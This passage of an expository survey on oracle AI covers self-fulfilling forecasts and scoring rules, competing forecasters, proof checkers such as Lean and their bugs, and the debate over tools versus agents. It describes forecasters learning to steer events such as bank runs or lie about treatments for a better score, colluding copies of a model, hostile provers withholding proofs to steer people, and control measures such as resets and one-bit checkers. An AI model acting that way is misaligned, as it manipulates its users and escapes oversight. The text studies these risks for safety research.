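| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.006 | 0.102 | 0.892 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. Compared with announcing 90%, it loses 0.006 points because it is less accurate but gains 0.078 because the outcome is more predictable. The best low forecast, about 3%, scores only 0.844. A forecaster that maximises its score will therefore announce a certain run, which makes the chance of one about 95% at a bank where it could have been 10%. It chooses this forecast because readers' reactions happen to make a near-certain run easier to bring about than near-certain calm, although the scoring rule doesn't reward bank failures as such.

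### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

The same thing happens with other proper scoring rules. The previous section built such rules from a strictly convex curve g. The expected score for announcing p is then g(p) + (f(p) − p)g′(p). At the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) g′(p) / g″(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. On the right, f′(p) is how strongly the forecast affects the event, g′(p) is how quickly an honest forecaster's expected score rises as the event becomes more likely, and g″(p) is how heavily the scoring rule penalizes small errors. The error is zero only if a small change in the forecast would not affect the event, or if g′(p) is zero, as it is at 50% under the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this almost never happens if the reaction f is drawn at random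 from a reasonably smooth distribution.

They also prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem. (A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only way to get the best expected score when the forecast has no influence.) For any such rule and any fixed point between 0 and 1, there is a reaction that has only that fixed point but for which a different forecast scores higher. Restricting an oracle to questions with a single, harmless fixed point would therefore not be enough.

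Even when an oracle's announcements only weakly affect the outcome, an inaccurate forecast can score best. Suppose a charity has an 87.5% chance of reaching its fundraising target if the oracle announces 87.5%, and every ten percentage points added to the announcement raise the actual chance by two. The honest forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.78. Announcing 100% raises the actual chance to 90% and scores 0.80, so the best-scoring forecast is off by ten percentage points.

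The equation for the error also limits its size. Let L be the most that the actual probability can move per unit of change in the announcement, which is 0.2 for the charity. Under the quadratic rule, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most L times the distance between the forecast and 50%, so it is never more than L/2. The charity's forecaster reaches this limit. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best-scoring forecast's distance from it is at most L/(1 − L) times the forecast's distance from 50%.

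Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the quadratic rule. For yes-or-no questions with straight-line reactions, the worst error was as large as the bound allows whenever the slope was 0.5 or less. For questions with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reactions, of which 948 gave a result in the time allowed. The average error was 0.10 and the median was 0.076, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced list of probabilities and the actual one. They conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in this setting. But nearly every forecast in these simulations substantially influenced events, unlike a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, which has a slope of about zero, so the figures don't show how often real forecasts would go wrong.

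Designers can shrink the error on yes-or-no questions by choosing a different curve. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g′/g″ is 1/K everywhere, so the error can't exceed L/K, and designers can make it as small as they like by raising K. But a large K makes the penalties very uneven. With L at 0.5, keeping the error below one percentage point takes a K of 50, and the rule then penalizes a small error near a probability of two thirds about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. A network trained under this rule might learn very little about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves such tight bounds has this defect.

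The exponential rule also makes the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others. It gives a higher score to 90% than to 10%, so in the bank example it still leads to a run. Mirroring the curve reverses the preference, but then the designers have to decide which outcome they want for each question, and much of the appeal of an oracle was that nobody would have to. The repair fails with three or more outcomes, because no proper rule can then guarantee arbitrarily small errors. When the forecaster's influence is slight, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

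### Reaching a fixed point without choosing it

A forecaster can also learn from outcomes without being rewarded for influencing them. Suppose the newspaper announces a probability, observes how often runs occur at similar banks, and announces that frequency next time. A forecast that starts at 50% moves to 47.6% and keeps falling until it settles at 10%, while one that starts at 70% moves to 71.8% and keeps rising to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods, including a form of gradient descent, reach fixed points in this way under suitable conditions. Each correction moves the forecast towards the latest outcome but treats that outcome as given, so the forecaster is not rewarded for having influenced it.

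The forecaster that starts at 70% still causes bank runs, but it isn't selected for causing them. Suppose readers stopped believing the newspaper whenever it put the chance of a run at 100%, so that the actual chance after such an announcement was 50%. The score-maximising forecaster would change its answer, because announcing 100% would no longer score well. The forecaster that started at 70% would still end at 90%, because the score for announcing 100% played no part in how it got there.

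This difference matters for whether an oracle is an agent, but an honest forecast can still do harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that it is always possible to make predictions that match the frequencies of the events they influence, but that these predictions can settle in poor equilibria. In some of its examples, the predictions are perfectly calibrated yet explain none of the variation in outcomes.

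Heitzig worries more about who picks the fixed point than about the influence of forecasts, since people ask for forecasts in order to be influenced. In one example, a startup founder asks how likely the company is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would each prove accurate once investors had read it. The question gives no basis for choosing among them, so a system that picks one is making a decision about the founder's life, and a capable system could learn to use that freedom.

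Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range of probabilities that a mathematical rule sets in advance. In the simplest version, one end of the range is the probability if the oracle declined to answer, and the other is the fixed point that repeated announcements would reach from there. If the bank would have a 30% chance of a run without any forecast, the answer is "10% to 30%", provided that readers react to a range no more extremely than they would to some single number within it. If the chance without a forecast were 65%, the answer would be "65% to 90%". The rule leaves the oracle no choice of answer, but the second answer could still help to cause a run. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that Scientist AI leaves any choice among fixed points to ordinary code with audited criteria.

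### Forecasts used to choose an action

Many forecasts influence events only through a decision that people make after reading them. The forecaster can then say what would happen under each possible decision. The NeurIPS paper *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. Suppose governments impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a large outbreak above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. No single forecast can then be right, because a high forecast prevents the outbreak and a low one lets it happen. (On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, the line jumps over the diagonal, where the two would be equal.) But "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct however governments respond. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives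 its temperature projections in this form, with one for each emissions scenario.

Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed actions. The list therefore has to be fairly detailed. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a professor asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. The forecaster can still influence what the professor orders, for instance by predicting a disappointing meal so that they pick something cheap.

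Conditional forecasts create another problem because only the chosen action gets tested. Othman and Sandholm demonstrated this in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells. In a medical version of the example, a clinic must choose between treatment A, which cures 50% of patients, and treatment B, which cures 25%. The clinic asks a forecaster about both and uses whichever gets the higher forecast. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

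If the forecaster is honest, the clinic uses A, and the expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it instead says that A cures only 20% of patients but tells the truth about B, the clinic uses B, and the expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.56. The forecast for B proves accurate, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false. The lie improves the score because B's frequent failures are easier to predict than A's mixed results, but half of the patients who would have recovered with A do not.

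Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when the decision-maker always takes the action with the most favorable forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can be written without specifying which outcomes are good. Boeken and colleagues extended the problem to many ways forecasts might determine decisions, and showed that under some of them the forecaster gains by misreporting even its forecast for the chosen action.

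The clinic could avoid this problem by choosing at random, with some chance of using each treatment, and giving extra weight to scores from rarely chosen ones. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to occasionally taking a terrible action. The clinic could instead pay the forecaster for cures, and Boeken and colleagues show how to add a bonus for accuracy. If the clinic knows that the treatments' cure rates differ by more than 20 percentage points, it can pay 1 for each cure and a bonus of at most 0.2. Steering the clinic towards B would then earn at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 that A earns from cures alone. This works only if the clinic can specify what it values, which is easy for cures and hard for most things people might ask an oracle about.

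The other solution from Boeken and colleagues is to remove the penalty for unpredictability. The clinic gives the chosen treatment to many patients, compares the cure rate with the forecast, and subtracts an estimate of the error due to chance. If n patients receive the treatment, a share r recover, and the forecast was q, the penalty is

(r − q)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true cure rate. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero whichever treatment the clinic uses, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the clinic towards B. But it can also lie about A without raising its expected penalty, as long as the clinic then uses B. The method needs repeated outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't be used to ask whether one particular bank will fail.

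### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids Othman and Sandholm's result by using more than one forecaster. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. The clinic takes the most favourable forecast for each treatment and then chooses the treatment that looks best.

Suppose two forecasters both say that A cures 20%. The clinic uses B, and both score zero because they are equally accurate about it. If one of them instead gives the true figure of 50%, the clinic uses A. The honest forecaster's expected accuracy is then −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, a net gain of about 0.22 for the honest one, so it is not stable for both to lie. Exaggerating also fails. If one forecaster says that B cures 90%, the clinic uses B, and a rival who gave the true figure of 25% wins. A forecaster also gains nothing by making outcomes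 more predictable, because that raises everyone's accuracy equally and each score is a forecaster's own accuracy minus its rival's.

Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters, the clinic chooses the best action in every equilibrium (a set of forecasts where no forecaster can gain by changing their own). The forecasters are also honest about that action. They have no positive reason to be honest about actions the clinic won't take, though a rival can exploit a sufficiently large lie. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so designers are unlikely to arrive at these incentives by accident.

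Hudson then tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. He designed the training so that the forecaster's adjustments accounted for its influence on the decision. Without competition, the forecaster became very accurate about the actions that the simulated decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results continued to improve.

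In a second experiment, Hudson began with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the same network removed the manipulation faster and more thoroughly than making the adjustments ignore the forecaster's influence. This is encouraging for repairing manipulative forecasters, but these manipulated only because Hudson had built the incentive into their training.

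The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to future work, but the assumption may matter a good deal. A forecaster that knows much more than its rival about treatment B can expect to beat the rival on B, so it gains if the clinic chooses B. Another problem is that forecasters that are wrong in the same way all score zero, and none has a reason to correct the others. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the ten language-model traders in a market were all right or all wrong much more often than if their errors had been independent.

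The theorem also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. They can't all raise their scores by colluding, because the total is always zero. But two forecasters that wanted the clinic to use B for some other reason could both make A look worse than it is, and each would still score zero, as they would by being honest. Competition would not deter them unless one of them cared more about its score than about the shared goal. Two copies of one model therefore seem a poor choice of rivals, because they would share any learned goal.

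### When would training produce a forecaster that steers events?

The score-maximising forecaster in these results takes account of its own influence. Whether training would produce such a forecaster depends on how the training uses outcomes. In the bank example, when the forecaster announces a 100% chance of a run, runs follow in 94.6% of cases. Supervised learning treats those outcomes as labels and pulls the forecast down towards 94.6%, and over many rounds towards 90%. Reinforcement learning would reward 100% more than 90%, with an average score of 0.892 against 0.82. It would therefore teach the forecaster to announce that a run is certain, even if nobody involved had considered how forecasts affect banks.

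Hudson lists four ways in which a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even though nobody deliberately trains it to:

- The model may search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to do so.
- Some selection process other than gradient descent may favour forecasters whose influence helps them, for example when developers copy the best-scoring versions of a model or when companies compete.
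- A model trained only on historical data may generalise in an unwanted way once it is in use and can tell that its forecasts affect events.
- Developers may come to build powerful models by some method that doesn't rely on gradients at all.

The second of these requires no foresight from the model. Suppose a company runs a hundred versions of a forecaster, each for a different town's bank, and every month replaces the worst-scoring versions with copies of the best. Versions that happen to be overconfident that a run will occur will cause runs, score well and be copied. The updates within each version may do nothing to encourage this, since the selection happens at the copying stage. Hudson cites Krueger, Maharaj and Leike for this route. Their 2020 paper *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* was an early warning that a learning system might gain by changing the data it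 later receives. In Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", published a year earlier, people argue over whether a forecasting machine would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

People commonly seek such effects. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) identifies traders who hold a contract whose payout depends on an asset's price, then trade the asset shortly before settlement to move that price. These traders have a stake and look for ways to profit from it, as a model on Hudson's first route would.

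Language-model forecasters have mostly learned from questions that were already settled. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model produced pairs of forecasts for resolved questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market. The researchers then trained it to prefer whichever forecast was closer to the outcome. If the event hadn't happened, for instance, a forecast of 5% ranked above one of 10%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a forecaster trained by reinforcement learning and tested on 1,265 Polymarket questions. If developers published a forecast before the event and then rewarded the model according to the outcome, such training could reward the forecast for helping to make itself come true.

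Training a model on past events may still leave open what it will do when its answers can affect the outcome. In the online discussion *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson doubted that training only on data the forecasts can't affect could teach a model incentives that carry over as desired to cases where they can. Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro about the theory that market forecasts influence markets, and had them forecast past booms and crashes. This tests whether knowing the theory affects the models' forecasts, but not whether they would use their influence over a market, because forecasts can't change past events.

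A model that forecasts its own behaviour can affect the outcome. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that language models are poor at predicting themselves. Across nine behavioural tests, their direct descriptions of what they would do were almost unrelated to what they did, with a correlation of 0.04. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, still below the 0.28 obtained by asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do. When the researchers trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned some narrow self-predictions, but the behaviour they were predicting also changed. Training caused that change, but selected for it only if it occurred because it made the predictions more accurate.

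Researchers could use the bank-run formula for a more direct test. They would take a forecaster trained only on past events, tell it how readers will react, and ask it for a forecast to publish. An answer of 10% or 90% would be honest, but wouldn't show how the model chose between them. If a model could correctly work out that publishing 100% would result in 94.6%, and still answered 100%, that would suggest it had given up accuracy for a more predictable outcome.

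## Theorem provers: answers that can be checked without trusting the system

Unlike a forecast, which can change the event it describes, a theorem follows from the axioms or doesn't regardless of whether it is published. Anyone can also check a proof by following its steps, whoever or whatever wrote it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Similarly, finding two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 is right takes only a moment.

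### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The statement and the proof are separate pieces of code. In its final form, the proof is a long expression that records which axiom, definition or earlier theorem each step uses. A small program called the kernel checks this expression and accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly the stated theorem.

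Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The first step uses the definition of "even" to write the numbers as 2a and 2b. The second uses an earlier theorem, the distributive law, to get 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The third uses the definition again to conclude that the sum is even. If the second step were instead 2a + 2b = 2ab, no rule would produce it, and the kernel would reject the proof however persuasive the explanation was.

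In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the software that turns what people type into complete proofs is untrusted by design. An attacker can bypass it, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a language model wrote the proof.

The kernel can have bugs, and a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions, and Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report. A second, independently written kernel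 had also accepted the disproof, because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the second bug.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. One has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both this kernel and the proof under heavy human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

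The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends a stricter procedure for both. Someone trustworthy first writes a file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. A program then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, confirms that the statement and all its definitions match the trusted file, and checks the result with several kernels.

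### Computer algebra as an oracle for mathematics

In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay proposed that safety researchers start with oracles limited to one field. Their main candidates were computer algebra systems such as Maple and Mathematica, which solve equations and calculate integrals. They thought the general question-answering systems of the time, such as IBM's Watson, were built in too many different ways to be worth analysing as oracles.

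Computer algebra systems are fast, but they sometimes give wrong answers. One gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is undefined when n is −1 (the correct answer is then ln x). A system may also simplify an equation such as (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 to x − 1 = 0 and return x = 1, where the original fraction is undefined. Theorem provers avoid such errors because they check every step, but writing proofs for them took a lot of work in 2017.

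Sarma and Hay therefore wanted to combine the two. One of their examples is a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. The theorem prover Isabelle handles the induction, in which each case follows from the one before. To get from x to x + 1, it needs to know that

(x + 1)⁵ = x⁵ + 5x⁴ + 10x³ + 10x² + 5x + 1,

and Maple supplies this expansion. When x is at least 5, the right side is less than 2.5x⁵. Since x⁵ ≤ 5ˣ by assumption, this is less than 5 × 5ˣ, which is 5ˣ⁺¹. Neither program could complete the proof alone.

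The combined proof is only as reliable as Maple's algebra, unless the theorem prover also proves each simplification. A system called HOLCAS does this, but rebuilding all of computer algebra this way would mean redoing hundreds of years of people's work. As an easier alternative, Sarma and Hay suggested marking the steps that rely on computer algebra and giving each a rough level of confidence.

Sarma and Hay listed several safety problems. An early error can spread through a long calculation and be hard to trace. A more general AI system that uses a mathematical oracle as a component could exploit the component's flaws to manipulate people, or give answers that are hard to verify and that advance a plan its users don't know about. They also reviewed controls for general oracles, including physical confinement, yes-or-no answers and resetting the system after each question so that it can't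 manipulate people over a long series of answers. They thought making components robust would complement these controls, because a more general system would have less to exploit. The false Collatz disproof exposed this kind of weakness in a theorem prover, a component they had considered sound.

### The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis that had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read. An ordinary computer reads one bit (a 0 or a 1) at a time, while a quantum computer can spread each look over many positions at once. This lets it use vastly fewer looks when the input has a hidden pattern, as in Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. Aaronson and Ambainis asked whether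 a quantum computer could save as many looks on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which almost never have such a pattern.

Earlier researchers had shown that after T looks, a quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits. Its degree is at most 2T, so each term multiplies together at most 2T bits. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates such polynomials with

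f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. x₁ and x₂ each have an influence of 0.02, and x₃ has an influence of 0.01.

An ordinary computer can estimate f by reading the most influential bit first. If x₄ is 1, f averages 0.7 over the other bits, and if x₄ is 0, it averages 0.2. Reading this one bit reduces the estimate's typical error from 0.27 to 0.10. With a larger polynomial, the computer keeps reading influential bits until the remaining polynomial is nearly constant. This method would fail if a polynomial could vary a lot without depending much on any one bit.

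The conjecture rules this out. It states that, however many bits there are, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree. PSI's system proved that for a given variance, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. An ordinary computer can therefore closely estimate the quantum computer's answer on most inputs, using a number of looks that grows no faster than a fixed power of T.

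The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them the system improved the result twice. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof and wrote an exposition for other experts. When he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it.

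In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released an earlier proof of the same conjecture, and Aaronson wrote about their proof in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. Keller and Klein retracted it after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. With a certificate, finding such a flaw doesn't depend on a reader, because the kernel checks every lemma.

### Trusting an answer and trusting its source

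PSI's announcement gives few details about how the system searched. The system ran several instances of a non-public Anthropic model inside PSI's own scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and uses its outputs. Aaronson does not know how much the scaffold contributed. PSI advertises its systems as "virtual physicists" in *Introducing Physical Superintelligence* (2026), but that marketing phrase is weak evidence about how they work.

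Over several days, the system presumably chose approaches that seemed likely to produce a proof, so it was probably an agent, at least in the limited sense that a chess engine is. The result is therefore not good evidence that a system without goals could find proofs this hard.

A theorem is equally secure whether its proof comes from a predictor, an agent with bad intentions or a person, because the kernel checks the same file in each case. Users don't need to know anything about the prover's motives. With a counterfactual oracle, however, they trust a forecast because they think the oracle had no reason to distort it, and if they are wrong about that, they have no reason to rely on the forecast.

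This protection covers only the answer. An agent with internet access could do harm during a three-day run before it submitted a proof, and checking the proof would not undo the harm.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is still basically an appeal to authority. Friedman does believe such theorems, but does not claim to know they are true before studying the proofs. This fairly describes most people's position, since few have read the kernel's code. But that authority is a program that many people have examined and attacked, which is a much better basis for trust than a new model's record.

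The difference matters when nobody understands the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Because the proof had a Lean certificate, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was fairly sure it was correct, although apparently nobody understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

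### Using a prover that may be hostile

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a 2022 LessWrong post, considers whether people could safely use a prover that is trying to harm them. People choose a statement for the system to prove, and the system sends its attempt to a checker. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, then discards the proof. If the checker has no bugs, the system can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof, whereas a low-bandwidth oracle can choose any answer on its list.

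The system can still choose whether to answer and how long to take. Releasing every result at a fixed time removes its control over timing. Preventing it from withholding answers is harder, because people can't easily distinguish a system that can't prove a theorem from one that won't. The system could withhold some proofs to steer people towards questions that suit its plans. The post treats this as a potentially fatal problem. People could commit in advance to a list of questions, but they would have to know beforehand what they needed to ask.

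A commenter objected that a single bit is not very useful, because learning that a design exists doesn't tell people what the design is. People could recover the design by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether any valid design is shorter than 1,000 characters and whether one of that length begins with "A". If they always ask for the shortest design, and for the alphabetically first when several are equally short, only one answer is correct, so the system can't choose the content.

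This requires a way to confirm a "no" answer, since there may be no short proof that a design doesn't exist. The post suggests interactive proofs, in which a checker asks random questions that a prover can reliably answer only if its claim is true. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides them, secretly swaps them or doesn't, and asks you which happened. If the balls were identical, you would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. It is unclear how much extra work the prover would have to do on hard problems.

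### Proving something other than what people meant

Lean can check that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

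Nobody can prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version requires the sum of the primes minus the even number to be zero, instead of requiring the two to be equal. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 counts as 0, and 3 + 3 meets the requirement for 20. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

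An expert can spot such a trick in a few lines, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. People also need to check which theorem the code covers. According to Xena, of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

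The explanation people read may also differ from the proof that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression is 1 but this product is −1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but Lean had not checked the argument the user had written.

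Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one point OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem uses five. Engineers or mathematicians who reuse an intermediate result from the paper may therefore be relying on something that Lean never checked, although this mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the main theorem.

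People can also make errors when they describe a theorem in ordinary language. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson pointed out that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and that it does not affect Shor's algorithm.

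### Harmful answers and questions without a checker

A correct answer can still do harm. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* lists breaking ciphers and finding software vulnerabilities among the things a checked oracle could do. A checker can confirm that a key opens an encrypted file, but not that the person who asked for the key owns it. The check also makes the oracle more useful to a thief, because it guarantees that the key works.

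Most practical questions also have no precise statement to check. Nobody has a formal definition of a good school or a fair contract, and moral advice has no checker either. Where a precise statement does exist, AI systems have become very capable. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote in November that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis already felt like last week's news when OpenAI settled a question from the 1960s about fast matrix multiplication.

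A proof can verify only part of the answer to an engineering question. A theorem prover could establish that a mathematical model of a dam withstands a flood of a given size, but not that the concrete is as strong as the model assumes or that next winter's flood will be no larger. The dam's manager would still need inspectors to check the concrete and a weather forecast to estimate the flood.

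## Language models: how text predictors became agents

For most questions, no proof checker can verify the answer, so people who want a safe oracle have to rely on how it works. One proposal from 2012 was that a very capable AI could work out the best course of action, show it to people and let them carry it out. Language models are a rough test of this proposal, because they began as predictors that could not act, and companies now run them as agents.

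### The case for tools

In 2012 the Singularity Institute was a charity working to give a future superintelligence "Friendly" goals, meaning goals in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute. Karnofsky put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if the institute built and switched on a superintelligence it believed to be Friendly, arguing that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

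Karnofsky preferred what he called a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to a person along with its likely effects and the other good options. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, and has no larger aim that it could advance by misleading a driver. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, so Karnofsky expected they could do so with advanced AI. He complained that discussions of oracles, including *Thinking inside the box*, assumed an oracle would be an agent trapped in a box.

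Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that much of the difficulty lies in showing people the plan. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. If a doctor asks why, the true answer may be a calculation nobody can follow. Designers will then want the tool to give explanations that people understand, which means choosing words for their effect on the reader. He also doubted that software's natural role is to give advice. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds without asking anyone, but people overlook these programs and notice the ones that consult them.

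The point about explanations is serious for plans that people can't check, but it applies only if designers select explanations by their effects. It doesn't apply to software that draws every route the same way for every driver.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same forum, points out a different problem. The best plan uses the available resources well, and the AI is one of them. If a hospital asked how to shorten its waiting list on a fixed budget, an AI that plans well might recommend putting itself in charge of the appointments. This involves no trickery, and the hospital may well agree.

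### Why agents might win

In 2016 the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is economic. People want results more than advice, and having a person approve each step slows the work down, by a larger factor as the AI improves. Suppose an insurance claim takes an hour, with 54 minutes of analysis and six of human review. If an AI does the analysis a hundred times faster, the claim takes about six and a half minutes, nine times faster than before. Without the reviewer it would take about half a minute, more than a hundred times faster than before.

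The reviewer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. For example, if the task is to find out which of two fertilisers works better, a tool has to use the data it is given, whereas an agent can plant another row of whichever one it is less sure about. A system can also choose which examples to learn from and how long to think about each question. Gwern adds a simple proof. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can, and sometimes more.

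The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has had enough experience to learn when to decline. It also compares only performance. An agent that matches a tool on every question could still be far more dangerous, so Gwern's argument would not refute Karnofsky's claim about safety even if it were entirely correct.

### Drexler's forecast of AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, forecast a growing range of AI services, each performing a bounded task, rather than a single superintelligent agent or tool. His main example is translation. A translation system might learn more about history, chemistry and psychology than any person knows, because such knowledge improves translations. But its task would end once it had translated the text it was given. Training it to translate well and efficiently would focus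 all that knowledge on translation and give the system no reason to make plans about the world.

In Drexler's forecast, general intelligence belongs to a whole collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones. AI would speed up AI research as companies automated one task after another, so no system would need to rewrite itself. Some of the services would be agents, such as the software that drives a car. Drexler thought that an all-purpose agent with open-ended goals would add little to these services, and that there would be little pressure to build one.

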